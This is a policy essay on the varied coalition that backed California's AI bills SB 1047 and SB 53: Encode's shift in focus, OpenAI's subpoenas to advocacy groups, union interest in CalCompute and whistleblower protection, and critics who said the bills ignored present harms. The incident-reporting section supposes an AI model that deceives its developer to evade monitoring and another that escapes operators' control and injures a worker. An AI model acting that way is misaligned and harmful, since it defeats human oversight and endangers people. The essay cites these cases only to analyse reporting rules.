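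They also proposed a law designed to make the claim true. A federal agency, modeled on the one that regulates car safety, would license both general-purpose AI and high-risk uses of narrower systems, and scrutinize the most capable models most strictly. Independent evaluators would test for bias, discrimination and manipulation as well as for loss of control and help with weapons of mass destruction. Before releasing an advanced system, a developer would have to show that it was fair and safe and that its benefits outweighed its risks. Because the same license would depend on addressing all these harms, nobody would have to choose which to put first. The plan resembled one from Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican.

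Encode did not get that law. Within months it was sponsoring SB 1047, which kept part of the plan's catastrophic-risk half but left out the tests for bias and discrimination. A group could sponsor the bill and still believe that the two causes do not compete, but it would have to pursue present harms through other bills, which would take more staff time. Encode had acknowledged that obligation in the letter, writing, "we refuse to abandon our unfinished efforts to mitigate existing harms".

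### What Encode kept

After Newsom vetoed SB 1047, Encode returned in 2025 to co-sponsor SB 53 with Economic Security California Action and the policy group Secure AI Project. Its language had changed. In the press release on the July amendments, Encode AI (2025) quoted Revanur on a "common-sense consensus" and its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, on why Californians need not choose between innovation and safety. Adam Billen, its vice president of public policy, made the same point after the bill became law, in a remark that Project Liberty's *From veto to victory* (2025) reprinted. None of them spoke of oppression, and the release does not mention discrimination or deepfakes. A sponsor that wants a governor's signature has good reason to talk this way, so the change is weak evidence that Encode's members had stopped caring about bias.

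That spring and summer, Encode had worked against a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws that Congress was considering. Encode says it led five open letters against the moratorium in six weeks, on behalf of more than 150 organizations and 850 parents. The moratorium threatened state laws on deepfakes and children's chatbots as well as frontier bills, so both causes needed it defeated. Such overlap was rare, and it let Encode's small staff serve both causes without dividing its time.

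In October 2026, at least one youth-led AI safety group still combined present-harm and catastrophic-risk goals. *Youth-led AI safety group demands protections for young users* (Gold, 2026) lists the group's main goals as preventing catastrophic risk, letting states pass their own laws, protecting people from digital fakes, and design that helps and protects users. The description fits Encode, but it could also fit another group. Like the 2023 letter, the list does not rank the harms by priority.

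### Who pays for it?

Encode's first funder was the Omidyar Network, eBay founder Pierre Omidyar's philanthropic organization, according to InfluenceWatch's *Encode Justice*. InfluenceWatch is a project of the Capital Research Center, a conservative group that tracks the money behind advocacy. Its profile is hostile, describing Encode as an activist coalition that wants "governance and censorship" of AI, and it calls the Omidyar Network left-leaning. If the profile is alleging donor influence, that influence would favor the progressive politics of Encode's early years rather than a focus on catastrophic risk.

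The more serious charge concerns Encode's later funding. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said in October 2025 that Encode had not "fully disclosed" its funding, and that OpenAI wanted to know whether it was working with "third parties who have a commercial competitive interest adverse to OpenAI". The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions* quotes Ann O'Leary, a lawyer for the company, accusing its critics of continuing to "duck, dodge, bob, and weave on who is really funding them". On this view, groups that look like independent citizens' organizations are a front for rich people with a stake in the outcome.

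Calvin replied that OpenAI seemed to have "a hard time believing" that Encode's people actually cared about the issue. He also said that Elon Musk, whom OpenAI suspected of funding Encode, did not. Goldman cites no evidence against that denial, but it covers only one donor, and Kwon's complaint was about disclosure in general. Encode could satisfy the complaint by publishing its donors' names, though a small group may fear that a company with OpenAI's resources would then turn its attention to those donors.

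### OpenAI's subpoenas

In early August 2025, while the Legislature was still considering SB 53, a sheriff's deputy came to Calvin's home with two subpoenas, one for Encode and one for Calvin personally (Krietzberg 2025, *OpenAI’s Legal Battlefield*). OpenAI's lawyers had issued them in Musk's lawsuit to stop the company from becoming a for-profit business. Encode was not a party to the case, but it had filed a brief supporting some of Musk's arguments.

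OpenAI did ask for any documents on Musk's involvement in Encode's founding, which happened when Revanur was in high school, according to a San Francisco Standard report quoted by the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI #15*. But OpenAI also asked for all of Encode's documents and communications about SB 53 or its "potential impact on OpenAI", according to Field's (2025) investigation for The Verge, *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI — then the subpoenas came*. Calvin says in The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas* that this would include messages to lawmakers, students and former OpenAI employees.

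Encode was one of at least seven nonprofits that had disclosed subpoenas by late October. OpenAI asked the Midas Project, a watchdog with one employee, for the name of every funder and the date and size of every gift. The San Francisco Foundation, a local grantmaker, received a subpoena even though it had told OpenAI months earlier that it had no relationship with Musk. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology reportedly had to produce its communications about SB 1047, which had failed almost a year earlier.

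Calvin waited to speak out until Newsom had signed SB 53, because he did not want a quarrel between Encode and OpenAI to overshadow the bill. He then accused OpenAI of using the Musk lawsuit as a pretext to intimidate its critics. Kwon answered that subpoenas are a routine way to gather information, that Encode had entered the dispute by filing its brief, and that the other groups had also seemed to oppose OpenAI's restructuring. He also denied that OpenAI had opposed SB 53, saying it had only offered comments on "harmonization with other standards".

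In a letter to the governor's office, OpenAI had asked California to treat a company as compliant if it had signed a safety agreement with a federal agency or joined a framework such as the European Union's AI code of practice. Calvin thought this could have exempted the largest developers from SB 53's main duties. Although OpenAI never formally opposed the bill, as Kwon said, Calvin could still be right that the company tried to gut it.

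OpenAI's explanation fits some of its demands better than others. Encode's brief took Musk's side on some points in his lawsuit, so OpenAI could reasonably ask whether he had paid for it. SB 53 would bind every large developer of frontier models, presumably including Musk's own company, xAI, so it would be a poor way for him to hurt a rival. It is hard to see how Encode's messages about the bill would have helped a court assess OpenAI's corporate structure, though OpenAI could have learned a good deal from them about who was lobbying for the bill and how.

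James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told Field that he struggled to see how Musk's funding of nonprofits would be relevant to the lawsuit, and that the searches would cost the groups heavily. Some OpenAI staff were also uneasy. Joshua Achiam, the company's head of mission alignment, wrote that its conduct "doesn't seem great" and that saying so was possibly a risk to his whole career.

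On August 29, a magistrate judge blocked OpenAI's related demands for further evidence about Musk's $97.4 billion bid for the company and any role Meta had played in it, citing the scope of what OpenAI sought (Koenig, 2025, *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role*). The order did not settle whether Encode had to comply with the subpoena it had received.

Encode refused to hand over any documents, saying Musk did not fund it. Calvin said OpenAI had not replied by October 10. Lawyers working for free had saved Encode thousands of dollars, possibly tens of thousands. The Midas Project fared worse, as every insurer its founder approached for legal cover turned him down, at least one explicitly because of the dispute between OpenAI and Musk. OpenAI later beat Musk at trial, but that result did not settle who funds Encode. In May 2026, Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Produce Testimony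 From Musk Case in Copyright Suits* (2026) described the victory as recent.

### Did donors manufacture the coalition?

Encode's history weakens the strong form of this charge. The group had a cause, a campaign and about 250 members by 2021, well before it sponsored a frontier AI bill. Its known link to Musk's money is indirect. His foundation had been a major donor to the Future of Life Institute, Encode's partner in the 2023 letter, but signing a letter together is not the same as receiving a grant. Shared positions do not prove common funding either, since Encode also shared a position with the bail industry.

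A weaker form of the charge is harder to dismiss. Donors may not have created Encode, but they could have drawn it toward catastrophic risk by paying for staff to work on that issue. Testing this would require knowing who gave what, and when. American charities file a public annual return, Form 990, that shows income and spending but usually not donors' names. Private foundations have to list the grants they make, so a researcher can often trace money through their returns, unless the donor gave through an intermediary fund. A large grant from a catastrophic-risk funder shortly before October 2023 would make the charge more plausible. If the first such grant came well after the letter, donors could hardly have caused the change, although they might have helped sustain it.

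Even a complete set of dates would not show why Encode moved to frontier bills. Funders look for groups that already agree with them, so grants tend to follow a group's views as well as influence them, and the financial records can look the same in both cases. The best evidence of donor influence would be a grant agreement that required Encode to work on frontier bills, or a record of its leaders changing position after a donor asked them to.

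It is also unclear whom Encode represents. By October 2025 it had three full-time employees, not including Revanur, who was still in college. A staff that small can speak for hundreds of young volunteers, but the size of the membership does not show how many of them had a say in sponsoring SB 53. Even with a full list of Encode's donors, the donor theory would do little to explain why two larger groups, SEIU and SAG-AFTRA, joined the SB 1047 coalition, because both unions are funded mainly by their members' dues.

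## What held such different groups together?

Apart from donors' money, the documents suggest six explanations for the coalition: a shared opponent in large technology companies, regret about social media, a belief that disasters fall hardest on vulnerable people, trust in expert warnings, provisions that served members' own interests, and the little effort needed to sign a letter. No single explanation fits every group. Distrust of technology companies and regret about social media explain the youth, parents' and women's groups fairly well. Self-interest best explains the support of Economic Security California Action, which wanted a public computing cluster. Most of the unions' support is harder to explain because the letters and committee records contain little about their reasons.

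### Two letters for one bill

Allies can support a bill for different reasons. Stix and Maas (2021) based a proposal on this point in *Bridging the Gap*, two years before the quarrel over the pause letter. They borrowed from constitutional law the idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people agree on a measure and set aside their disagreement about why it is right. They thought it suited urgent practical problems where nobody is likely to settle the underlying disagreement soon or has time to work through it. They gave the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as an example.

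Stix and Maas argued that a public split between scholars of AI's "near-term" and "long-term" effects would weaken both camps' influence. Nanotechnology researchers had a bitter public debate in 2003 and, in Stix and Maas's view, missed a chance to shape policy. Scientists who opposed antimissile systems in the 1950s and 1960s agreed on concrete goals and helped prepare the ground for the 1972 treaty limiting such systems. Stix and Maas chose these cases to illustrate their argument, so the cases show that unity can help but not how often it does.

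On August 7, 2025, 34 signatories wrote to the chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee in support of SB 53, the successor to SB 1047 (Encode, 2025). They included the ironworkers and the California Federation of Labor Unions, as well as the Future of Life Institute and Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory. The signatories said the bill would address risks that included "AI-enabled hacking or biological attacks, and loss of control".

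On September 24, Encode (2025) and 22 other groups, mostly youth, parents' and privacy organizations, wrote to Newsom in support of SB 53. Their letter opened with the damage social media had done to young people and did not mention biological attacks or loss of control. Much of the rest, which explains how the bill followed the recommendations of Newsom's expert working group, is nearly identical to the August letter, so the sponsors could keep their description of the bill while changing the reason for supporting it. Six organizations signed both letters.

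Stix and Maas warned that such agreements can be too vague to matter, though a bill with deadlines and penalties is hardly vague. They also warned that agreeing quickly on one policy can end a discussion that would have led both sides to prefer a different one. Both sides might have come to prefer the federal license that Encode and the Future of Life Institute proposed in 2023, which included tests for bias as well as for weapons, though Congress was probably a bigger obstacle to it than SB 1047 was. Stix and Maas also conceded that their proposal assumes urgency, which others might contest. People who think discrimination is urgent but catastrophe is not have no reason to enter such an agreement.

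### A shared opponent

Many of the present-harm advocates were already fighting large technology companies over other issues. NOW's president saw SB 1047 as part of that fight, and Consumer Watchdog wanted to call the companies' bluff. In Economic Security California Action's *California Assembly Passes SB 53* (2025), the group's director, Teri Olle, accused "tech titans" of "fearmongering" to avoid accountability.

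"Big Tech" was a convenient shared name for the groups' opponents, but they did not all mean the same companies. The parents' and youth groups meant companies that run social media platforms. Olle meant Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which dominate the market for rented computing power. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the developers the bills were mainly about, were not known for either business.

Anthropic's support for SB 53 is the main evidence against the view that hostility to AI companies was the groups' main bond. The bill analysis by staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) devotes more than a page to Anthropic's letter of support and lists the company as a supporter alongside SEIU, the ironworkers and ParentsTogether Action. Elon Musk, who owns an AI company, had supported SB 1047. If hostility were the main bond, endorsements like these should have driven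 some allies away. The list is imperfect evidence that they didn't, since the staff warned that some advocates might not have had time to update their positions after the latest amendments. Still, the groups seem to have cared more about regulating the companies than about defeating them.

### The lesson of social media

The fullest comparison with social media is in the September 2025 letter. The groups wrote that policymakers had "failed to see what was coming" fifteen years earlier, and that some of the same companies were now leading the race to build advanced AI. They argued that early disclosure rules would have let the public see what the platforms were doing to children. They also argued that legal protection would have let Frances Haugen and Arturo Béjar, former Facebook employees who disclosed what the company knew about harm to young users, come forward years sooner.

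This is a good answer to the demand that legislators wait for demonstrated harm. Parents' groups had watched legislators wait as the evidence accumulated, until the companies were rich and their products were part of daily life. It also draws on these groups' long experience of how companies and legislatures behave when a new product might be dangerous, so a mothers' organization can make the argument even though it cannot judge whether a model would help someone grow a pathogen.

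Haugen's example is a weaker argument for SB 53 in particular. The bill protects employees who report a danger from a catastrophic risk, and its definition of that risk requires a single incident. Haugen reported damage spread over millions of teenagers and many years, so a social media bill with the same definitions would probably not have protected her. The groups added, correctly, that companies were building their most advanced models into services that young people already use, which does connect frontier models to children. But the bill asks developers to publish assessments of catastrophic risk, and these would not cover a chatbot that is bad for a lonely 14-year-old.

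The comparison is also selective. People have worried early about many technologies that turned out to do little harm, and a legislature that acted on every such worry would pass many useless laws. Social media shows that waiting can be harmful, which is a reason to take precautions that impose little burden, such as disclosure, but it can't show that frontier models will be dangerous.

The parallel with social media explains well who joined. Mothers Against Media Addiction, socialmediaharms.org and NoSo November, which signed in September, plainly cared about social media before they cared about frontier models. Both women's groups had drawn the parallel a year earlier in their letters about SB 1047, as The Verge noted, and ParentsTogether Action had used it too. The sponsors were handing out talking points at the time and could have suggested the theme, but the groups already had the grievance.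 The unions are the exception, as none of them signed the September letter.

### Vulnerable people and expert warnings

NOW argued that disasters would fall disproportionately on women and other vulnerable groups, which is the reason one would expect from a civil-rights organization. The argument does not seem to have spread far, and neither of the SB 53 letters includes it. It would also justify supporting almost any bill against almost any disaster, so it cannot explain why a group chose this bill. If it were a strong motive, the large civil-rights organizations should have been among the first to join, but the ACLU, the NAACP and the Leadership Conference were not on the lists for SB 1047.

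Trust in experts explains more. Both women's groups and the artists relied on it in 2024, but the experts disagreed. Fei-Fei Li, a prominent Stanford computer scientist, opposed SB 1047 while Geoffrey Hinton supported it, so a group that deferred to experts would have had to choose among them. This was less of a problem by 2025. Newsom had appointed Li and two others to lead a working group on frontier models, and the signatories of both SB 53 letters could quote its report to him. They could also point out, as they did in August, that the developers themselves warned of serious risks.

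The timing suggests that expert warnings alone did not bring these groups together. The experts' 2023 extinction statement brought in no unions, and SEIU and the ironworkers were listed as supporters only once there was a bill to support. People could also support a precaution while doubting those who proposed it, as the comedian Adam Conover did when he backed SB 1047 but dismissed talk of a robot uprising.

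### Why a campaign for economic justice wanted CalCompute

From the day Wiener introduced SB 1047, Economic Security California Action had its own reason to support the bill, which was the public computing cluster. Its announcement, *Landmark CA legislation would create 'public cloud' allowing equitable AI access* (2024), put the cluster in the headline and the safety rules lower down. In it, Olle argued that a handful of corporations dominated the AI market and that people with brilliant ideas could not afford the computing power to pursue them.

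Natalie Foster, president of the affiliated Economic Security Project, explained the economics in CalMatters' *If California actually wants to lead on AI* (2025), a commentary she wrote after the veto. Training an advanced model takes data centers full of specialized chips. Amazon, Google and Microsoft own most of that capacity, so a newcomer has to rent from its competitors. Foster wanted a public option, which she compared to the Postal Service: a state-run alternative that would operate beside the private providers without needing to make a profit. She also pointed to New York's $400 million Empire AI, a university consortium's computing project, and wrote that CalCompute had been "hidden in the bill" while the press argued about safety.

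For her organization, then, a frontier AI bill was a way to get an antimonopoly measure through the Legislature. Olle made the case more mildly in NationofChange's *California Assembly introduces law to advance safety of artificial intelligence* (2025), placing CalCompute in a California tradition of public investment that included stem cell research. When Wiener tried again in 2025, he kept CalCompute from the start. The Emerging Technology Observatory, a research project that catalogs AI laws, listed the March text as *California SB 53 March 2025 (CalCompute and Whistleblowers)*. CalCompute and the whistleblower provisions were the two parts of SB 1047 that offered the most to partners who did not work on catastrophic risk.

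If the Legislature appropriates money, SB 53 sets up a 14-member consortium inside the state's Government Operations Agency, but only to plan a computing cluster called CalCompute. The consortium must develop a framework, which the agency must send to the Legislature by January 1, 2027. It must cover the state's existing computing infrastructure, what CalCompute would cost to build and maintain, who would govern it and who could use it. The cluster must be "fully owned and hosted", with staff to run it and train its users, and the consortium must try to place it within the University of California. The university may accept private donations for the cluster and is on the committee's list of the bill's supporters.

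The allies described the CalCompute provision very differently depending on the audience. In August they assured the Appropriations Committee that it would add no state cost, because it depended on a later appropriation. In late September, Economic Security Project's *Governor Newsom Signs SB 53* (2025) strayed further from the bill's text, announcing a law that "creates CalCompute" and would dilute a concentrated market.

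Catastrophic-risk advocates could support CalCompute for a different reason. An official summary of an early SB 1047 text, which CalMatters reproduced, gave the cluster a "primary focus" on both research into the safe deployment of large models and "equitable innovation". A safety researcher at a university would want time on the cluster to find out how models fail, while a startup would want it to build models. Computing time is scarce, so someone will have to decide who gets it. The two aims also conflict more deeply, because cheaper access to computing could eventually put powerful models in more hands. The bill leaves these questions to the consortium, and through it to a future Legislature.

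### What labor got

SB 53 reserves three of the consortium's seats for "impacted workforce labor organizations", and the Speaker of the Assembly fills them. SB 1047 only listed such organizations as possible members. Four seats go to universities and national laboratories, four to technical experts, and three to ethicists, consumer advocates and similar groups. The committee's staff do not explain why labor received a fixed share.

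The rest of the section suggests a reason for labor's interest. The consortium must recommend how the state can give priority to its current public-sector workers when it builds and runs CalCompute. If California owned the cluster instead of renting capacity from a private provider, public employees, many of whom SEIU represents, could do the work instead of the provider's staff. Public ownership served both Economic Security California Action's aim of weakening three large companies and a public-sector union's aim of keeping jobs in the public sector. Seats on the consortium would help labor ensure that the planners kept those jobs public.

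This is an inference about motives. SEIU and the ironworkers backed SB 1047 before the bill listed labor organizations among its planners, so the seats are unlikely to have caused their support unless someone had promised the seats privately. The seats could still have rewarded that support or kept it for the second attempt, but they would be a modest reward, since they carry only three of 14 votes on a body that writes a report.

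SB 1047 had included whistleblower protection from early on, and its appeal to unions is easier to see. California's Labor Code mainly protects employees who report lawbreaking. At an AI company, a manager might release a model without running the tests that company policy requires and break no law, so an employee who reported this might not be protected. SB 53 partly closes that gap. It protects covered employees who tell the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager that they reasonably believe the developer's activities pose "a specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also set up an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates on the investigation to the person who made the report.

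The whistleblower protection covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They are a small group of specialists, made smaller when amendments removed contractors, and few of them belong to the unions that signed. Ironworkers and home-care aides gain nothing from it directly. Their unions stood to gain a precedent that an employee who warns of danger deserves protection even if the employer has done nothing illegal.

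The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations complained that SB 53 "rewrites California's already robust whistleblower protections for just one industry" and set a poor precedent. They argued that the Labor Code already protects people who report unsafe working conditions, and that employees and managers at a research company may honestly disagree about what counts as a risk. Unions might welcome the precedent that worried these groups, since it could lead to similar protections in other industries.

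Catastrophic-risk advocates also wanted the whistleblower clause because a developer's own staff will usually know about a dangerous model before any outsider does and could warn others. Unions saw whistleblowers as workers with a grievance against an employer. The same legal language serves both groups, which may be why so few people in the coalition argued about it.

### The price of a signature

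Supporting these bills could be very easy for an organization. The page *Join the SB 1047 coalition* asked individuals to write their own letters to Newsom and offered no template, but an organization only had to fill out a form to have its name added to a letter of support.

The September 2025 letter contradicts itself about who would receive developers' reports of serious incidents. One paragraph correctly names the Office of Emergency Services, but another names the attorney general, who was the recipient in August, before the latest amendments. The outdated sentence appears in the August letter in the same words, so whoever drafted the September letter probably copied it. The error is harmless, but it suggests that not all of the twenty-three organizations that signed the letter compared it with the bill. The committee's list of supporters also includes Encode three times, as "Encode",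 "Encode Ai Corporation" and "Encode Justice".

Signing took little effort, which could explain why some organizations signed late and did nothing else, but it doesn't explain the sponsors' involvement well. Encode's staff spent much of two years on these bills and received subpoenas from OpenAI. SAG-AFTRA's leaders put their own names on a second letter when the union wanted Newsom's goodwill on other matters. The ease of signing also can't explain who stayed out, since it was as easy for the NAACP, which didn't sign, as for NOW, which did. Easy signing lets a group express a mild preference, but the group must already have that preference.

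### Why sponsors look for unlikely allies

The sponsors had good reason to make joining easy. In Congress, committees tend to favor bills supported by a wide range of industries and causes, according to an analysis of organizations' positions on more than 4,700 bills introduced between 2005 and 2014. Committees did not show the same preference for large coalitions of similar groups or for coalitions that gave heavily to campaigns. The proposed explanation is that committee chairs have little time and do not want to spend it on bills that will fail, so support from groups that seldom agree is a useful sign that a bill can pass.

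Phinney reached a compatible conclusion in *Strange Bedfellows* (2017), a study of lobbying before the federal welfare reform of 1996. Groups that represented poor people had little money, and made up for it by working with partners unlike themselves, who had different resources and contacts. *Diverse Lobbying Coalitions and Influence in Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking* (Dwidar 2021) examined organizations' joint comments on nearly 350 rules that federal agencies proposed between 2005 and 2015. Agencies favored the recommendations of coalitions with many types of organization, but did not favor those of bipartisan coalitions or coalitions dominated by business interests.

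The August 2025 letter fits this research well. Its signatories included an ironworkers' council and an AI forecasting group, a very unusual pairing, and they addressed it to the chair of the Appropriations Committee, which can quietly stop a bill. But the studies concern federal institutions, and none of them examined AI. Cause and effect are also hard to separate in these studies, since varied groups may gather behind a bill because it already looks likely to succeed. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 even though it had a varied coalition by the end.

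This research explains why catastrophic-risk advocates would want a union's endorsement better than it explains why a union would give it. In *Counterproductive interest group polarization*, an interview with Grossmann (2025), the Purdue political scientist Jesse Crosson said that interest groups increasingly take positions outside their expertise to unite their party's coalition. An actors' union writing about bioweapons looks like an example, but a union that wanted to please its party would have done better to stay quiet about SB 1047, because Democrats had no common position on it. Nancy Pelosi, Ro Khanna and Zoe Lofgren opposed the bill, and the Democratic governor had not yet made up his mind.

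### Where their interests part: incident reporting

Everyone in the coalition could endorse incident reporting, and this provision shows how far their agreement extends. The best guide to the union's position is a letter on a different bill, SB 7, which covers software that employers use to discipline or fire people. The California Federation of Labor Unions (2025) urged Newsom to sign it, asking for a human reviewer who would have to find corroborating evidence and for workers' access to 12 months of their own data. The table extends those demands to incident reporting and compares them with what an organization worried about extinction would probably want.

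| | A union | An extinction-risk group | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What to report | Any harm to a worker, including an unfair dismissal | Warning signs of mass casualties or loss of control, even if nobody is hurt | Four kinds of critical safety incident, most of which require actual harm |
| Which systems | Whatever the employer uses, however simple | The most capable models, including those a company uses only internally | Frontier models |
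| Who reports | The employer, and workers themselves | The developer | The developer must; the public may |
| Who sees the report | The worker and the union | Officials able to act, with dangerous details kept secret | State officials; the public gets an anonymized annual summary |
| How soon | Before the worker loses pay | Within hours or days | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
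| What follows | Reinstatement or compensation | Stronger controls, or a halt | Fines of up to $1 million for large developers that fail to report |

Suppose a warehouse's scoring program wrongly marks a packer as slow, and she loses her job. Her union would call that an incident, but SB 53 doesn't require anyone to report it, because the program is probably not a frontier model and the harm is not physical. Now suppose a lab's newest model deceives its developer to evade monitoring, outside any test meant to provoke such behavior. If that materially increases catastrophic risk, the developer must report it even though nobody was hurt. An extinction-risk group would consider this one of the most valuable reports the state could receive, while a union could do very little with it.

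A union and an extinction-risk group would sometimes want the same report. If a frontier model running equipment at a chemical plant escapes its operators' control and burns one worker, the developer has to tell the state, because SB 53 sets no minimum number of injuries for an incident of that kind. The union would then want to know whose model it was and what went wrong, so that it could protect other members and help the injured one make a claim. It would not learn this from the state's annual summary, which leaves out names, and the report itself is exempt from California's public records law. An extinction-risk group might accept that secrecy if it made developers more candid or kept useful details from attackers. The coalition did not have to settle this disagreement to support the bill, but it would have to if a legislator proposed opening the reports to injured workers and their unions.

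## How was SB 1047 accused of ignoring present harms, and how did its supporters answer?

On August 7, 2024, three weeks before the Assembly voted on SB 1047, Representative Zoe Lofgren of San Jose wrote to the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener. Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, told him that she rarely gave the Legislature her views on state bills. She charged that the bill ignored present harms and urged the Legislature to put it aside for further study. Business groups were repeating the charge two days later, and by August 15 seven more House Democrats from California had joined her in a similar letter.

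### Lofgren's letter

Lofgren devoted one paragraph of a three-page letter, which House Science Committee Democrats (2024) posted online, to present harms. She wrote that SB 1047 seemed "heavily skewed toward addressing hypothetical existential risks" and largely ignored "demonstrable" risks, naming misinformation, discrimination, nonconsensual deepfakes, environmental impacts and workforce displacement. She said there was little scientific evidence that advanced models led to mass casualties or weapons, but ample evidence that discrimination and misinformation were already a problem.

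Lofgren's version of the present-harms-first objection was about evidence. She did not say that SB 1047 was taking hearings, money or votes away from other bills, or that AI companies were behind it. She cited one paper for her claim about the evidence, by Sayash Kapoor and colleagues, on the societal impact of open foundation models, which are general-purpose models whose weights anyone can download. SB 1047 also covered models whose weights companies keep private, so the paper supports only part of her claim.

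Most of Lofgren's letter was about other problems. She wrote that no standardized test existed to let a developer confirm that a model could cause a critical harm, yet the bill tied liability to unfinished guidance. She argued that developers who feared liability for other people's misuse would stop publishing their models, that startups would not build on a model its developer could switch off at any time, and that some companies might leave California. These complaints would have applied equally to a version of SB 1047 that also covered deepfakes and discrimination. Lofgren cited the neglected harms as a reason to think the bill would do little good, but she proposed no amendment to cover them.

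She did support CalCompute and the whistleblower protections, so she wanted to keep roughly the parts of the bill that had attracted the present-harm allies and drop the parts that catastrophic-risk advocates had joined to support.

### Seven more House Democrats

Ro Khanna, who represents part of Silicon Valley, issued his own statement on August 13, which Opportunity Now's *Silicon Valley Reps* reprints. Khanna said he had been pushing for regulation to protect workers and to address misinformation, deepfakes and growing wealth inequality. He agreed that AI needed legislation but thought SB 1047 would be ineffective and would punish small businesses. He was more specific than Lofgren about what to do instead, saying lawmakers should start with clear labeling of AI-generated products, which he called "the most immediate issue at hand", and then turn to privacy and antitrust rules.

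Khanna's list calls for dealing with present harms first. Nothing on it would stop a cyberattack or a pathogen, so it can replace SB 1047 only if those dangers can wait. The Legislature was already considering bills on AI-generated content that month.

Khanna and Lofgren then joined Anna Eshoo, Scott Peters, Tony Cárdenas, Ami Bera, Nanette Barragán and Lou Correa in asking Newsom to veto the bill if it reached him. According to Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* (2024), the eight wrote that SB 1047 was skewed toward "extreme misuse scenarios and hypothetical existential risks". This was a fairer description than Lofgren's because it mentioned misuse, and much of the bill concerned people who might use a model for an attack. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, called the bill "well-intentioned but ill informed" in a statement that Longterm Wiki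 reproduces, and she too pointed to Lofgren's letter.

An Assembly committee substantially amended SB 1047 on the day the eight members wrote. Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) wrote to Assembly Speaker Robert Rivas four days later, acknowledging the improvements but still opposing the bill. They no longer called the risks it addressed existential, but they objected that it dealt with speculative misuse instead of demonstrable misuse, such as scams and nonconsensual pornography.

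Lofgren's side also wanted to prevent weapons of mass destruction by controlling the physical tools needed to make them. They argued that a California law could not stop someone from publishing a dangerous model in another state, but federal rules on equipment and materials would apply everywhere. In September, Lofgren's committee took up nine bills, including one on biosecurity standards for nucleic acids, the material of genes (Lofgren, 2024, *Ranking Member Lofgren's Opening Statement for Full Committee Markup of Nine Bills*). Lofgren's side thus accepted biological weapons as a possible threat but doubted that regulating the models was the way to prevent them.

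In a footnote to the letter to Rivas, Lofgren and Eshoo cited testimony that Emily M. Bender, one of the four critics of the pause letter, had given to the House Science Committee in October 2023. They said it "directly contradicted many of the assumptions underpinning SB 1047". The House members got at least part of their case from a leading researcher of present harms, and had heard it before the bill was introduced.

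### How trade groups used the objection

L.A. Area Chamber (2024) joined the opposition on August 9 with a statement that praised Lofgren and said the bill overemphasized hypothetical risks and neglected issues like misinformation. CalChamber (2024), the state's chamber of commerce, publicized Lofgren's letter the same day. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce later cited Lofgren and Khanna in a letter to Newsom, and two technology associations, SIIA and CTA (2024), cited the eight members' letter.

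NetChoice (2024), a technology trade association, and seven other groups went further in a joint letter asking for a veto. They called the harms "entirely theoretical" and said, correctly, that nobody had yet misused a general-purpose model to cause mass casualties. In support, they cited a study that concluded that systems like ChatGPT cannot acquire new skills on their own and therefore pose no existential threat. But a terrorist who wants help with a weapon does not need a model that learns on its own, so the study has little bearing on most of what SB 1047 covered.

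Todd O'Boyle of the Chamber of Progress, another of the eight groups, made the same point in the group's *SB 1047 passes amidst growing chorus of opposition*. He accused the Legislature of passing laws based on "science fiction fantasies" and said the bill had more in common with *Blade Runner* or *The Terminator* than with the real world.

These groups had not reliably supported laws on present harms. The Chamber of Progress, whose members include Meta, Google and Amazon, opposed a 2024 bill to limit addictive social media feeds for minors, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* (2024). NetChoice also opposed it, and had sued to block an earlier California law on children's online privacy. CalChamber (2024) and its allies formally requested a veto on September 6, and their request opened with liability, shutdown requirements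 and the duty to verify customers' identities. They seem to have cared mostly about what the bill would cost their members and to have found Lofgren's argument useful.

Opponents of other AI laws could also demand evidence of harm. An UnHerd article quoted a critic who wanted policymakers to look for "tangible examples of harms, not hypotheticals". The article also questioned California's rules on election deepfakes, because there was little evidence that such videos had affected elections. Lofgren listed misinformation as a demonstrable risk, so a strict demand for demonstrated harm would have threatened some of the bills that the House members preferred to SB 1047.

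### Present-harm advocates were less hostile

Legislators and industry were the loudest in accusing SB 1047 of ignoring present harms, but some people who worked on those harms made the same objection. A critic named Hanna told CalMatters (2024) that she would much rather see lawmakers consider banning facial recognition in criminal investigations, where it had already led to racial discrimination. She also wanted government standards for potentially discriminatory technology that contractors adopt. She said SB 1047 "got the most noise for God knows what reason". Her complaint was close to the argument that the bill drew attention away from present harms, which Lofgren had not made.

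Sarah Myers West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, a nonprofit that supports AI regulation, saw the same gap but did not treat it as a reason to reject the bill. She told ABC News that it was "great to see" a bill that dealt with harms before products reached the market, but added that many current risks remained unaddressed, including bias in the algorithms that set workers' pay or control access to health care. Accountable Tech (2024), a group that campaigns against online disinformation, welcomed the bill's "crucial guardrails" when the Assembly passed it.

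No major civil-rights group had registered opposition to the bill by June, and the best-known nonprofit opponent was probably Mozilla, which develops the Firefox browser. Its president told Roll Call that the bill would shut out people who build on open-source software, but he did not complain that it neglected deepfakes or discrimination.

### Wiener's reply

Wiener answered Lofgren in a letter on August 11. On present harms, he wrote that the risks SB 1047 addressed were severe but not existential, and that California handles separate problems in separate bills. He said that nine other AI bills dealt with the harms she had named, and that some of the companies fighting SB 1047 were fighting those bills too.

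Wiener is right about the word "existential". SB 1047's threshold for harm was far below human extinction, and his examples were new pathogens and cyberattacks on the electric grid or the banks. Lofgren's mistake was understandable, though, because one of the bill's sponsors was the political arm of the nonprofit behind the 2023 extinction statement, and Senate staff had called regulation especially urgent for existential risks.

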